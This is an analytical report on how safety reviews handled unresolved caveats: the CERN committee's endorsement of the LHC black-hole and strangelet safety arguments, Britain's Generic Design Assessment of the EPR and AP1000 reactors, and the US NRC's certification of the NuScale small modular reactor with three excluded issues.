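Neutron stars are far denser still and could stop practically any black hole that hit them, but their magnetic fields are also far stronger. Even in the weakest fields that Giddings and Mangano considered, a proton arriving at right angles to the magnetic axis reaches the surface with at most 1.8 × 10¹⁷ electronvolts, barely enough to match the LHC.

One of two proposed ways round this uses the many neutron stars that orbit an ordinary companion star. A cosmic ray could hit the companion and make a neutral black hole, which would then fly into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. Over a billion years, a typical pair gets the equivalent of about two million years of full exposure. Even if only a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons, that would produce about ten black holes of 14 TeV, and one would be enough to destroy the neutron star. The argument gets weaker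 if heavy nuclei make up an even greater share of the cosmic rays.

The other route uses neutrinos, nearly massless particles that have no charge, so magnetic fields don't deflect them. The most energetic cosmic rays should produce them by colliding with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. On this basis, a neutron star should acquire more than 5,000 black holes of 14 TeV every million years.

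Giddings and Mangano thought this bound was very good but did not treat it as certain. No experiment in 2008 was sensitive enough to measure the expected neutrinos. Even if they were detected, they might rarely form black holes, because in some speculative theories neutrinos and quarks live in slightly different places in the extra dimensions and would rarely come close enough to each other.

### The committee's opinion

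The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's four-page *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* ends by stating that the committee "fully endorse[s]" the LSAG report's conclusion that there is no basis for any concern about new particles or forms of matter at the LHC. This is a full endorsement in the terms of the first section, and it contains no condition that CERN had to meet before starting the machine.

The opinion treats later colliders differently depending on the danger. For vacuum bubbles, the committee was confident about the LHC "or any future accelerator", because cosmic rays collide head-on in space at higher energies than any experiment on Earth will reach. For strangelets, it limited its conclusion to the energy of the LHC. For black holes, it wrote that the white-dwarf argument was entirely valid for the LHC but "would need further work" to apply to colliders of much higher energy. The neutron-star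 argument could cover those energies, but it relied on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that, though highly plausible, still needed confirmation, which the committee expected "in the coming years".

The table above shows why white dwarfs have too little matter to stop much heavier black holes. In six dimensions, doubling a black hole's mass from 7 to 14 TeV multiplies the matter needed to stop it by ten. On the same assumptions, a 28 TeV black hole would need about 65 units, while a white dwarf of 1.2 solar masses provides only 38. A collider running at 100 TeV could in principle make black holes heavier than 28 TeV.

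Cosmic rays with enough energy to match a collider's collisions also become scarcer as the collider's energy rises. To match a 100 TeV collision, a proton would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts, some fifty times as much as for the LHC. An iron nucleus would need about 3 × 10²⁰, but the most energetic cosmic rays in the 2008 report reach around 10²⁰. If the cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, fewer natural collisions match the LHC's energy, though the number is still large, and there might be almost none that match the full energy of a 100 TeV machine.

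The caveat appears in the opinion's part on black holes but not in its conclusions, which refer to white dwarfs and neutron stars together as "compact stars" and call the data about them irrefutable. A Council member who read only the conclusions would not learn that one of the two arguments still needed confirmation.

In a press release shortly before the first beam, CERN (2008) reported the unanimous endorsement and quoted its director general as calling any suggestion of risk "pure fiction", but left out the sentence about later colliders. Because the release was about the LHC, the omission didn't mislead anyone about that machine, but it made people less likely to remember the caveat when the next collider came along.

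### The caveat after 2008

The committee trusted that later research would address this limit of the evidence, but its opinion did not name anyone to extend the white-dwarf argument or to check whether the cosmic-ray and neutrino measurements had been made. It also did not specify how many of the cosmic rays would have to be protons, or how many neutrinos a detector would have to see. In an issue register, the obvious deadline would be the approval of a collider well above 14 TeV, and the obvious owner would be CERN or its Council, but the committee assigned neither.

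Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did some of the further work in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*. They set out to do for a 100 TeV machine what the 2008 work had done for the LHC, but only for black holes. They had in mind the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor to the LHC that could ultimately reach this energy. Both worked at the Moscow institute where Tkachev had worked when he co-wrote the LHC report, and their introduction mentions no request from CERN.

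Their calculations again leave five and six dimensions as the cases to worry about. In those cases, a stable black hole inside the Earth would take at least about 100,000 years to grow dangerous, which is short compared with the remaining life of the Sun. With more dimensions, it would take longer than the lifetime of the Solar System. They also confirmed that white dwarfs stop only some of the fast black holes at these energies, and they examined sources of black holes in space that Giddings and Mangano had not considered.

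According to the abstract, the astrophysical evidence excludes stable charged black holes at 100 TeV. This is useful but does not resolve the committee's caveat, which concerned neutral black holes. Charged black holes were the easier case because the Sun can stop them at these masses.

Sokolov and Pshirkov also improved on the earlier paper's estimate of how many black holes would stay inside the Earth. Giddings and Mangano had simplified the calculation by giving every black hole the lowest possible mass and the same sideways momentum. At 100 TeV, the assumption about mass alone would lower the estimate to between 50% and 70% of the correct value. The conclusion about the LHC still holds, because Giddings and Mangano had assumed for the sake of argument that some black holes would stay. But the correction was not published until eight years later, and neither the five-member panel nor the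 full committee had mentioned the issue in their opinion.

A paper like this can provide evidence for closing the caveat, but someone responsible for the next collider would still have to read it and record a decision. The High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade that aims to raise the collision rate sevenfold, is less of a problem because the energy of each collision stays within the range the committee endorsed. If total collisions rose by the same factor, the Earth would have been through the equivalent of about 14,000 such programmes instead of 100,000. The white-dwarf argument would hardly change, because it is evidence that collisions at LHC energies do not produce dangerous black holes, however many collisions there are.

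### When the argument itself may be wrong

Four months after the Council meeting, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute raised a more general objection. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is only the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

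P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, and the second is the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by the probability of that case. A safety report normally estimates only P(X|A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it one chance in a thousand of being flawed. Even then, the reader thinks catastrophe would be unlikely, again with a chance of one in a thousand. The total is

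(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term. Making the report's own figure smaller would therefore achieve very little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano, in a talk at the same Oxford institute, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If we replace one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in this example, the total falls only from 1.001 to 1.000 in a million.

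A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top journals. Physics papers may be more reliable, but physicists have made serious mistakes too. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

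RHIC is a closer example. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that has survived, even if most planets are destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² a year, so the flaw was harmless, but the experts had missed it. The same objection applies to CERN's remark that nature has done the equivalent of running the LHC 100,000 times "and the planet still exists". It has much less force against the argument from the survival of white dwarfs, since most of them could vanish without killing any observers.

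Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. They multiplied probabilities by the world's population, by then 6.5 billion, as Kent had when criticizing RHIC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula would have to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low number without an argument for it, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the safety report.

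The formula follows from the basic rules of probability, so any disagreement must be about the numbers, mainly P(X|not A). A mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger. If Giddings and Mangano had miscalculated how white dwarfs stop black holes, Hawking radiation would presumably still destroy the black holes, and the LHC would probably make none anyway. Someone who finds extra dimensions of the right kind very unlikely could reasonably put P(X|not A) far below 0.15%, but would then be relying on the sort of theoretical judgement that the white-dwarf argument was meant to make unnecessary.

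One objection is that the formula would make even trivial acts look dangerous, since nobody can show that dropping a pencil has zero chance of destroying the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also applied their reasoning to their own paper and found that even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate in their example should still rise to about one in ten million.

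Several independent arguments can make a safety case much stronger. Ord and colleagues praised the black-hole paper for having three in sequence: black holes decay; if they do not decay, they stay charged and the Earth or the Sun stops them; if they are both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars show that they are harmless. If each argument had a one in a hundred chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

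The failures are not fully independent. The first two arguments fail together only if Hawking radiation does not exist and the Schwinger mechanism does. The two effects rest on such similar physics that this combination is less likely than if they were unrelated, which strengthens the case. But the arguments also share weaknesses. The second and third both need reliable figures for cosmic rays, and the same two physicists set out all three in one paper. If a single mistake could defeat every argument, the chance that they all fail is at least as high as the chance of that mistake.

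For this reason, Ord and colleagues recommended having other people repeat the calculations and having a team of devil's advocates try to show that there is a danger. The committee's panel read and discussed the documents, but its opinion describes no recalculation or opposing team. Sokolov and Pshirkov's later correction suggests that a second calculation in 2008 would have been worth doing, even if it had left the verdict unchanged.

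### The lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC also sued in the United States and Europe. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that by late 2009 no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe, because no suit had got past questions of jurisdiction. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the plaintiffs asked a federal court in Hawaii for an injunction to stop the machine. The court dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of subject-matter jurisdiction. Suing CERN in its host countries, France and Switzerland, was no easier, because the laboratory is an intergovernmental organisation with immunity from legal process in both.

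A judge who did reach the merits would have had trouble finding a neutral expert. As Johnson notes, every potential witness had a personal stake, whether in a scientific career or in their own safety from a black hole. He proposed that courts examine how the safety work was done as well as the physics. A judge could ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, and whether the scientists might have made mistakes, been credulous or neglectful, or been affected by bias or outside influence.

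## Britain's interim approvals of reactor designs

British nuclear regulators number their caveats and withhold permission to build until the reactor's designer has resolved the most serious ones. CERN's reviewers, by contrast, made no one responsible for their caveat about later colliders and set no deadline for resolving it.

Building a nuclear power station in Britain requires a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the nuclear safety regulator, and then ONR's consent to the construction work that matters for safety. Since 2007 ONR has also reviewed the safety cases of reactor designs before licensing sites for them. This review, called Generic Design Assessment (GDA), covers everything about the reactor that would be the same at any site. Correcting a design mistake costs much less before construction begins.

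### Who assesses, and how

According to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 design completes UK regulatory assessment*, GDA is voluntary and a matter of policy rather than law, but the government expects it for every new project. The vendor applies to the government, and a minister asks the regulators to begin. ONR assesses safety and security, while the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales assess environmental effects. The vendor pays for the regulators' time but cannot choose its reviewers.

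The first two designs to get through the main assessment were the EPR, from the French companies EDF and AREVA, and the AP1000, from the American company Westinghouse. Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR and AP1000 pass UK design assessment* reported that more than 60 staff took part in the four-year review.

The review had four steps. After a preparatory step, inspectors examined the vendor's safety claims in Step 2, the arguments for them in Step 3 and the evidence in Step 4. They checked samples of the safety case, with help from technical contractors. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) states that assessing a whole safety case is seldom possible or necessary.

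The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes its assessment reports and a list of the remaining issues. For the EPR, it also published a table online that links each issue to the vendor's plan for resolving it and to a report on how ONR closed it. The table is an issue register in the sense used in the first section.

### What an interim acceptance permits

Interim acceptance was partly a response to the regulators' mid-2011 deadline, which was set mainly for reasons of energy security. About halfway through their assessment, according to World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011), it became clear that they would have to leave some technical issues for later.

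The regulators called a problem a "GDA Issue" if it was, in the Environment Agency's words, "particularly significant but still resolvable". The vendor had to write a resolution plan for each issue, and the regulators would grant interim acceptance only if they found the plans credible. By autumn 2011, the only plans still missing were those on the lessons of that year's Fukushima accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Update issued on UK GDA progress* (2011).

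The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepted both designs on an interim basis on 14 December 2011. Its letter for the EPR, *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011), is valid for ten years and lists the 31 open issues in an annex. ONR wrote that its "current intent" was to refuse consent for safety-related construction of the nuclear island, the part of the plant that contains the reactor, until EDF and AREVA had resolved all 31 issues and received final acceptance.

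"Current intent" is weaker than a legal prohibition, since a regulator can change its mind. But ONR was promising to withhold a consent that only it could give. The CERN committee had no power to withhold approval for a future collider.

ONR uses four instruments, which differ in what they allow:

| Instrument | What ONR means by it | Effect on construction |
|---|---|---|
| GDA Issue | The problem is significant, but the vendor has a credible plan to resolve it | Blocks safety-related construction of the nuclear island |
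| Interim acceptance | The vendor can probably resolve every GDA Issue | Permits nothing new by itself |
| Final acceptance | The design is suitable for construction on licensed sites | Ends the GDA, but the builder still needs a site licence and consents |
| Assessment finding | The future site licensee must supply more evidence or do more work | Does not block final acceptance, but falls due at a later milestone, such as loading fuel |

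The Environment Agency issues parallel acceptances. Neither regulator gives final acceptance while a GDA Issue is open, whereas the American regulator can certify a design and leave an unresolved issue out of the certificate.

### One year and five years

EDF wanted to build EPRs at Hinkley Point in Somerset, so it had good reason to hurry. Even so, I-Nuclear's *EDF, Areva overhaul UK EPR design review efforts to meet end-year deadline* (2012) reported that EDF and AREVA were at one point about four months late with their answers. ONR's table lists revised plans or schedules for 20 of the 31 issues.

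In December 2012 ONR closed twelve issues at once, bringing the total closed to 30 (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Twelve more issues closed on UK EPR reactor design*, 2012). The remaining issue concerned the documents on which final acceptance would rest, which had to reflect all the changes EDF and AREVA had made to resolve the others. ONR's assessors decided on 7 December to close it, and final acceptance followed that month. ONR announced on 28 March 2013 that all the detailed reports on the issues were public (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2013), so outsiders had to wait up to about three and a half months after the decision to read some of the reasoning behind it.

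The AP1000 had 51 open issues when it received interim acceptance, and Westinghouse immediately paused the process. Westinghouse had no customer in Britain until its majority owner, Toshiba, bought into a company that planned three AP1000s at Moorside in Cumbria. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *AP1000 design acceptance confirmation* dates the restart to 2014 and final acceptance to March 2017. Wagman (2017) noted in *UK Regulators Approve Westinghouse AP1000 Nuclear Design* that news of the final acceptance came a day after Westinghouse announced it would reorganise under bankruptcy protection.

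The pause accounts for most of the difference between one year and five. The work itself also took much longer, since ONR spent almost three years closing the AP1000's issues. The pause did not harm safety, because nobody could build an AP1000 in Britain while the issues were open. At Brookhaven, by contrast, the collider ran for years while its critics' objections were recorded only in their papers.

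The Office for Nuclear Regulation (2017) confirmed in its formal letter that all the AP1000's Generic Design Assessment (GDA) issues "have been closed", but in the accompanying summary it described "sufficient progress against each of the GDA issues". The second phrase could mean the same as the first, or it could mean that some work remained.

### The EPR's control systems

A reactor's control and instrumentation includes the sensors that detect trouble and the equipment that responds, for example by shutting down the reactor. The EPR's designers had put most of this work on two computer platforms, Teleperm XS and SPPA-T2000. The protection system, which performs the most important safety functions, ran on Teleperm XS. Other systems ran on SPPA-T2000, including some meant to protect the reactor if Teleperm XS failed.

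ONR's inspector objected in Step 3 that the arrangement was too complex and its systems too closely connected. The same company had originally developed both platforms, so one mistake might affect both. Less important systems could send signals to the protection system, although British practice normally allows signals only in the other direction. The control room also had no displays or manual controls of the highest safety class.

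The inspector also thought it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to support EDF and AREVA's reliability claims with evidence. The companies claimed that Teleperm XS would fail at most once in every 100,000 times the reactor needed it, while nuclear standards normally allow no claim better than one in 10,000 for such a system. Their claim for SPPA-T2000 was at that limit. When they used more credible numbers in their analysis, the plant's estimated risk came close to ONR's basic safety levels or exceeded them.

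ONR raised the matter as a formal "Regulatory Issue" in a letter of 16 April 2009. In response, EDF and AREVA agreed to make communication from the protection system one-way, with any exceptions justified individually, and to add displays and controls of the highest class. They also lowered their reliability claims and added a third system that does not use computers for its safety functions:

| System | Original claim (failures per demand) | Revised claim |
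|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised backup | – | 1 in 1,000 |

If the systems fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ under the original claims and 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ under the revised ones, so the backup exactly offsets the lower claims. But if a shared sensor or a common design error can disable all three systems, the true chance could be far higher than one in a billion.

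### From objection to closure

ONR closed the Regulatory Issue in November 2010, before all of its key points were resolved. EDF and AREVA had dealt with most of them, and ONR moved the rest to a "Regulatory Observation". Some of those points were still open at the end of Step 4 and became a GDA Issue with nine actions. A second GDA Issue covered the non-computerised backup, because EDF and AREVA had promised it but had not supplied its design in time.

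EDF and AREVA then sent ONR 24 documents about the backup, and ONR replied with 13 sets of questions. One concern was that operators might depend on a computerised display to see the backup's status, and that this display would be little use after a computer failure. EDF and AREVA confirmed that a non-computerised panel would also show the backup's status.

EDF and AREVA also submitted an analysis of how different the two computer platforms were. It showed that the platforms shared some hardware and software, and the companies proposed to replace some of these components and avoid using others. Their first argument that the systems built on the platforms were sufficiently diverse did not meet the inspector's expectations. A revised version answered most of the objections, and the inspector left the rest for the site stage.

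The inspector closed both issues before the backup was finished. Some of its modules still needed design work, and the evidence on response times was a preliminary justification for one representative function, based on data from existing modules. The inspector judged this enough to show that the approach was sound. This was a fair reading of ONR's request, since the action on diversity required only as much justification as the design allowed before construction. Closing the issues meant that ONR accepted the design changes and the method for justifying them, but EDF still had to apply the method to the finished equipment.

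### A finding at Hinkley Point C

The remaining work on diversity became assessment finding AF-UKEPR-CI-037. It requires the site licensee to:

- complete the diversity analysis for all three platforms and the systems built on them;
- remove inconsistencies between the criteria for different systems (one scheme's levels 1 and 2 were another's 2 and 3);
- make sure that the final equipment includes the replacements for the shared components.

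The finding carried over to Hinkley Point C, EDF's power station in Somerset. *FOI202208023*, a list of EPR findings that the Office for Nuclear Regulation released in 2022 under freedom of information law, gives the milestone for CI-037 as the release of the Teleperm XS cabinets for delivery to the site. EDF was therefore responsible for resolving the finding by that milestone, but the table has no status column, so it does not show how far EDF had got.

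ONR ties findings to events because construction schedules slip. In a reply that Lowry (2021) posted on his blog, ONR said it had estimated the original milestones before the project began and had since refined them. For example, CI-031, a related finding on the overall architecture, was originally due before the delivery of mechanical, electrical and control safety systems to the site. By 2022 it was due at the release of the Teleperm XS cabinets. The new milestone is easier to check, but the change shows that a due point can move after the reviewers have given their verdict.

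Findings are also harder to follow than GDA Issues. ONR told its correspondent that it had compiled the information on Hinkley Point C's findings from many separate reports on its website. A member of the public who wanted to follow CI-037 would have had to search through those reports or know to ask ONR.

### Hard questions, cost and delay

One objection to assessment findings is that they let the regulator approve a design while postponing the hard questions. ONR's answer is that some of the evidence cannot exist yet. The inspector's report explains that information was missing because EDF and AREVA had not done the detailed design, and that ONR would assess this information through normal regulation as it became available. ONR can also still refuse consent at the site.

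This argument is convincing for the response time of a module whose design is unfinished. It is less convincing for diversity, because the plant's risk estimate depends heavily on it. If the analysis fails when the cabinets are ready to ship, EDF may already have poured a lot of concrete. ONR would have the same power to refuse as in 2012, but refusing would cost far more, and everyone involved would be under pressure to work around the problem.

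The EPR's assessment took more than five years, from July 2007 to December 2012, and vendors with approval abroad may wonder why they also need Britain's. In *Nuclear regulations in transition*, the safety consultancy Adelard argues that harmonised regulation would reduce costs and delays but does not happen in practice. A safety case that satisfies American regulators may not satisfy ONR, or vice versa, because American regulators mostly check compliance with set requirements, whereas ONR sets goals, makes more use of probabilities and expects the vendor to argue that its design meets those goals.

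A slow review can also be worthwhile. EDF and AREVA substantially changed the EPR's control systems because of objections from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). While resolving another issue, they identified further changes themselves, including a new signal to shut down the reactor. ONR's inspector expected these further changes to improve safety significantly.

### The newer process and the Rolls-Royce SMR

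The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators revised the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) in 2019 to make it more efficient and flexible, apply lessons from earlier assessments, and prepare for small modular reactors, which their makers hope to build mostly in factories. GDA now has three steps, ending in a detailed assessment. ONR's *New GDA guidance for requesting parties* (2019) applies to all later assessments.

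The regulators can now also give a vendor an outcome other than final acceptance or refusal. According to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* (2023), the requirements for final acceptance have not changed.

The assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR, a 470-megawatt reactor, began in April 2022. NS Energy's *UK SMR Competition* reported in 2024 that the design had finished Step 2 and was moving to Step 3, the detailed assessment. The government had contributed £210 million and private investors £280 million, partly to speed the design through GDA. Taxpayers are therefore helping to pay for a safety case that a public regulator will judge.

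In *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR*, a Step 2 report by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an inspector found no fundamental safety shortfall that could prevent construction, "subject to the provision and assessment of suitable and sufficient supporting evidence". That condition is too general to enter in a register. The verdict is reasonable for that stage, since the inspectors had yet to examine most of the evidence, and it commits ONR to very little.

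The project has gone ahead before the assessment is complete. In 2026 Great British Energy – Nuclear, a public company, signed a contract with Rolls-Royce SMR for the country's first small modular reactors, at Wylfa in Wales. Business News Wales' *Landmark Agreement Secures Next Step for Small Modular Reactors at Wylfa* reports the government has allocated £2.6 billion to the contract and the wider programme, though a final investment decision is still to come. World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the construction company Skanska had just completed a demonstrator of the bearings that will isolate the plant from earthquakes. The design appears to have still been in Step 3 then, without final acceptance.

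Other vendors use the process differently. Tomorrow's World Today's *Advanced Reactor Hits Key Milestone in Former Coal Plant Transformation* reports that the American company Holtec finished Step 2 for its SMR-300 with no fundamental shortfalls but 14 areas to improve, and that its partner EDF plans to move to site-specific assessment. This may save time, but it leaves more of the detailed evidence for the site stage. X-energy's Xe-100 entered GDA in September 2026. X-energy (2026) expects the assessment to take about three years and hopes to reuse safety analyses that the American regulator has reviewed.

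## The NuScale reactor and the three issues left out of its certificate

Unlike Britain's regulators, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a reactor design while excluding from the certificate any issues it could not judge. It certified the NuScale reactor this way in 2023, excluding three issues. An expert committee that also reviewed the design had a fourth concern, serious enough to delay its verdict, but the certificate does not exclude that issue.

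NuScale Power, the developer, applied for certification at the end of 2016. Its plant has up to 12 small reactors, called modules, in one pool of water. Each produces about 50 megawatts of electricity and sits inside its own steel containment vessel. Water circulates through the core without pumps. The core heats the water, which rises through a central chimney (the riser) and spills over the top. The water then transfers its heat to the steam generators and sinks back to the core through the gap around the riser (the downcomer). After an accident, valves open and the module should cool itself without electricity or pumped water.

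### The staff and the committee

The NRC's staff do most of the reviewing. They question the applicant, check its calculations, watch tests and write a safety evaluation report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) then reviews both the application and the staff's evaluation. Congress set up the committee by statute, and the Atomic Energy Act allows it up to fifteen members, whom the NRC's commissioners appoint for four-year terms. The committee therefore depends on the same commissioners as the staff, but neither the staff nor the applicant chooses its members.

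NRC regulations require ACRS to report on the safety of every design submitted for certification, so its review of NuScale was mandatory. The committee gives its views only in published letters. It cannot block an approval, but the staff normally answer its recommendations in writing. NRC's public list, *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports*, gives the dates of each letter and its reply. The committee sent two letters about NuScale on 29 July 2020, and the staff answered both on 25 August.

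The NRC staff also keep a list of unresolved points. In June 2018, for example, they asked NuScale whether the table of events that the design must withstand should include a scenario in which the reactor restarts after a shutdown. They tracked the question as Open Item 15.0.0.1-1. A confirmatory item is closer to being resolved than an open item, because the staff and the applicant agree on the answer and the staff only have to check that the next revision of the application contains it.

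The committee reads the staff's evaluation twice, first with its open items and again when none remain. NuScale's evaluation had reached the second stage by February 2020. The staff had no more questions, but that did not mean they had found every problem. The staff later noticed that they had relied on inconsistent statements about the steam generators, and the committee was about to raise a problem that the evaluation barely mentioned.

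### Boron-poor water

For its second reading, the committee picked five subjects that cut across the chapters of the evaluation, including the emergency cooling valves, the steam generators and boron. Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons and so restrains the chain reaction. The committee feared the following sequence:

1. After an accident, the water level in the reactor vessel falls below the top of the riser, and the usual circulation stops.
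2. The water around the core boils. Its boron stays behind, so the steam contains almost none.
3. The steam condenses on the steam generators and the vessel wall. The condensed water collects in the downcomer and dilutes the boron there.
4. Operators refill the vessel, or faulty equipment lets water in. When the level reaches the top of the riser, circulation restarts and may sweep the cold, boron-poor water into the core.
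5. The chain reaction restarts, possibly fast enough to damage the fuel.

According to an internal NRC document, NuScale recorded errors in its analysis on 27 February 2020, after ACRS meetings had drawn attention to boron dilution. On 1 June, the committee wrote in *NuScale Areas of Focus* (ACRS, 2020) that it could not reach a final conclusion on the reactor's safety until the boron problem was resolved "to our satisfaction".

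The committee also distrusted NuScale's risk figures. NuScale estimated the chance of core damage at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year for each module, more than 300,000 times lower than the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴. But the calculation left out boron dilution accidents. If these damaged a core once in a million years of operation, the total risk would be over 3,000 times NuScale's estimate but still 100 times lower than the benchmark. The omission made the figure nearly useless as an estimate, but it did not show that the reactor was unsafe. Ord and colleagues had raised a similar objection to very small risk estimates for the LHC.

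Jose March-Leuba, the committee member who led on the subject, objected to NuScale's early attempt at a remedy. Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* reported his complaint that it needed ten valves to work without fail, which he called "10 single failure points". In the version the committee finally reviewed, NuScale had put holes in the riser so that borated water could still reach the downcomer after the water level dropped below the top of the riser. It had also changed the settings at which safety systems activate.

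This solved the problem for the period before the emergency cooling valves open. NuScale calculated that the downcomer would keep enough boron to prevent a restart, and the staff confirmed the result for the first 72 hours. But once the valves open, the water falls below the new holes, which then no longer help. In a range of accidents, including small pipe breaks, the boron in the downcomer could within a few hours drop below the level needed to prevent a restart.

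At least one member of the staff was worried about the same period. *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (Lu, 2020) set out evidence for a formal "non-concurrence" with the approval of the design change. The staff as a whole took a more favourable view. They found that the core would stay under water and that, for most of the fuel cycle, it would not restart if operators did nothing. They thought core damage was unlikely if operators made a mistake while refilling the vessel.

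The committee was not convinced that anyone had shown how to refill the vessel safely. Operators could not measure where the boron was, and NuScale had not yet written the procedures for refilling. The staff's confidence rested partly on two papers from the NRC's research office. In *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, March-Leuba (2020) complained that neither the safety evaluation nor the staff's presentations to the committee had covered the papers' results in detail.

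### The committee's verdict

The committee nevertheless gave its verdict on 29 July 2020, eight weeks after declining to. In ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), it found reasonable assurance that the reactor could be built and operated "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". It recommended certification "subject to the staff's proposed exclusions", which were the three matters that the NRC later left out. It also asked to review three unfinished pieces of work:

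- tests to qualify the emergency cooling valves for long service;
- a strategy for recovering from boron dilution without damaging the core;
- an updated risk analysis.

This was a conditional endorsement, but its conditions varied in strength. The exclusions would bind a future applicant once the NRC put them into a rule. The three pieces of work were requests from an advisory body. A request to see a recovery strategy is much weaker than the committee's position on 1 June, when it would not call the reactor safe without a resolution. The committee had a practical reason to wait, because the recovery strategy depends on equipment and procedures that did not exist yet. But it had also concluded that the strategy needed a stronger technical basis than NuScale had documented, which is odd to leave open in a finding of reasonable assurance.

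The members disagreed on two points. Some thought NuScale should have finished its work on the steam generators before receiving any approval. Some also objected to an exemption from the rule on keeping a reactor shut down. If the most effective control rod stuck outside the core late in the fuel cycle, the reactor could restart a day or two later as it cooled. The committee expected power of at most 2%, too little to threaten the fuel, and most members accepted the exemption because the risk was so low. The others wanted NuScale to strengthen the design instead. All members agreed that the exemption should not become a precedent. The letter does not name or count the dissenters.

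March-Leuba filed his own view under his name in October. He described three ways refilling the vessel could push boron-poor water into the core, and wrote that to his knowledge neither NuScale nor the staff had evaluated most such scenarios. He accepted that a full analysis could wait until the rest of the plant was designed, but he wanted it done before the NRC issued a combined license, the permit to build and operate a particular plant.

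On 4 November the committee closed the correspondence with the dispute unresolved. ACRS (2020) disagreed with the staff's response to three of its recommendations on boron, said it planned to raise the matter when someone applied for a license, and asked for no reply. The caveat was therefore clearly recorded and due to be addressed at a sensible time, but only the committee itself had promised to pursue it.

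### What the certificate leaves out

NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) took effect on 21 February 2023. It treats three matters as unresolved and lists what a license applicant who uses the certificate has to supply:

| Matter | What was missing | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Shield wall beside the modules | Dose calculations assumed a solid wall, although steam, water and ventilation lines pass through it | Enough shielding around the openings to keep radiation within the planned limits |
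| Line for monitoring gases after an accident | No estimate of the dose from leaks, or of the dose to a worker closing the valve by hand | Doses from leaks within the limits for the control room and for people outside the plant |
| Steam-generator tubes | No validated way to predict certain flow oscillations and the stresses they cause | That the tubes stay intact and leak-tight, with a method of analysis to support this |

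The oscillations arise because water boils inside NuScale's steam-generator tubes, whereas in existing reactors of this type it boils outside them. When the flow into a tube changes, the density of the steam-water mixture further along changes a little later. This delay can make the flow surge back and forth, and even reverse. A restrictor at the inlet of each tube is meant to prevent the oscillations.

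NuScale's description of this restrictor became weaker with each substantial revision. In 2018 NuScale wrote in its application that the device "precludes" the oscillations. In 2019 the device was meant to reduce them "to acceptable limits", and in June 2020 to reduce "the potential" for them. The staff had based parts of their evaluation on the two earlier versions. NuScale had also tested the restrictors only in forward flow, and the documents it cited for the validation of its computer model did not contain that validation. The staff found these gaps after writing the evaluation with no open items.

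The NRC justified all three exclusions by arguing that the issues were narrow and that a later applicant could settle them without harm to safety or standardisation. This argument is persuasive for openings in a wall but less so for the steam generators. The NRC called that issue isolated too, but it also said that a broken restrictor could damage several tubes at once, which could disturb the natural circulation and emergency cooling on which the design depends. If the tubes failed their analysis, the applicant might have to change much more than the restrictors.

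### Finality

Certification is valuable to a developer because of what the NRC calls issue finality. Once the NRC has resolved a safety question in a certificate, opponents of a particular plant have no right to raise it again in the licensing hearing. The NRC itself may not demand a different design, a new test or further analysis of a resolved matter unless it meets strict criteria, for example that a change is necessary to protect the public adequately. Applicants can use the NuScale certificate for 15 years, and it remains valid for a plant licensed under it until that license ends.

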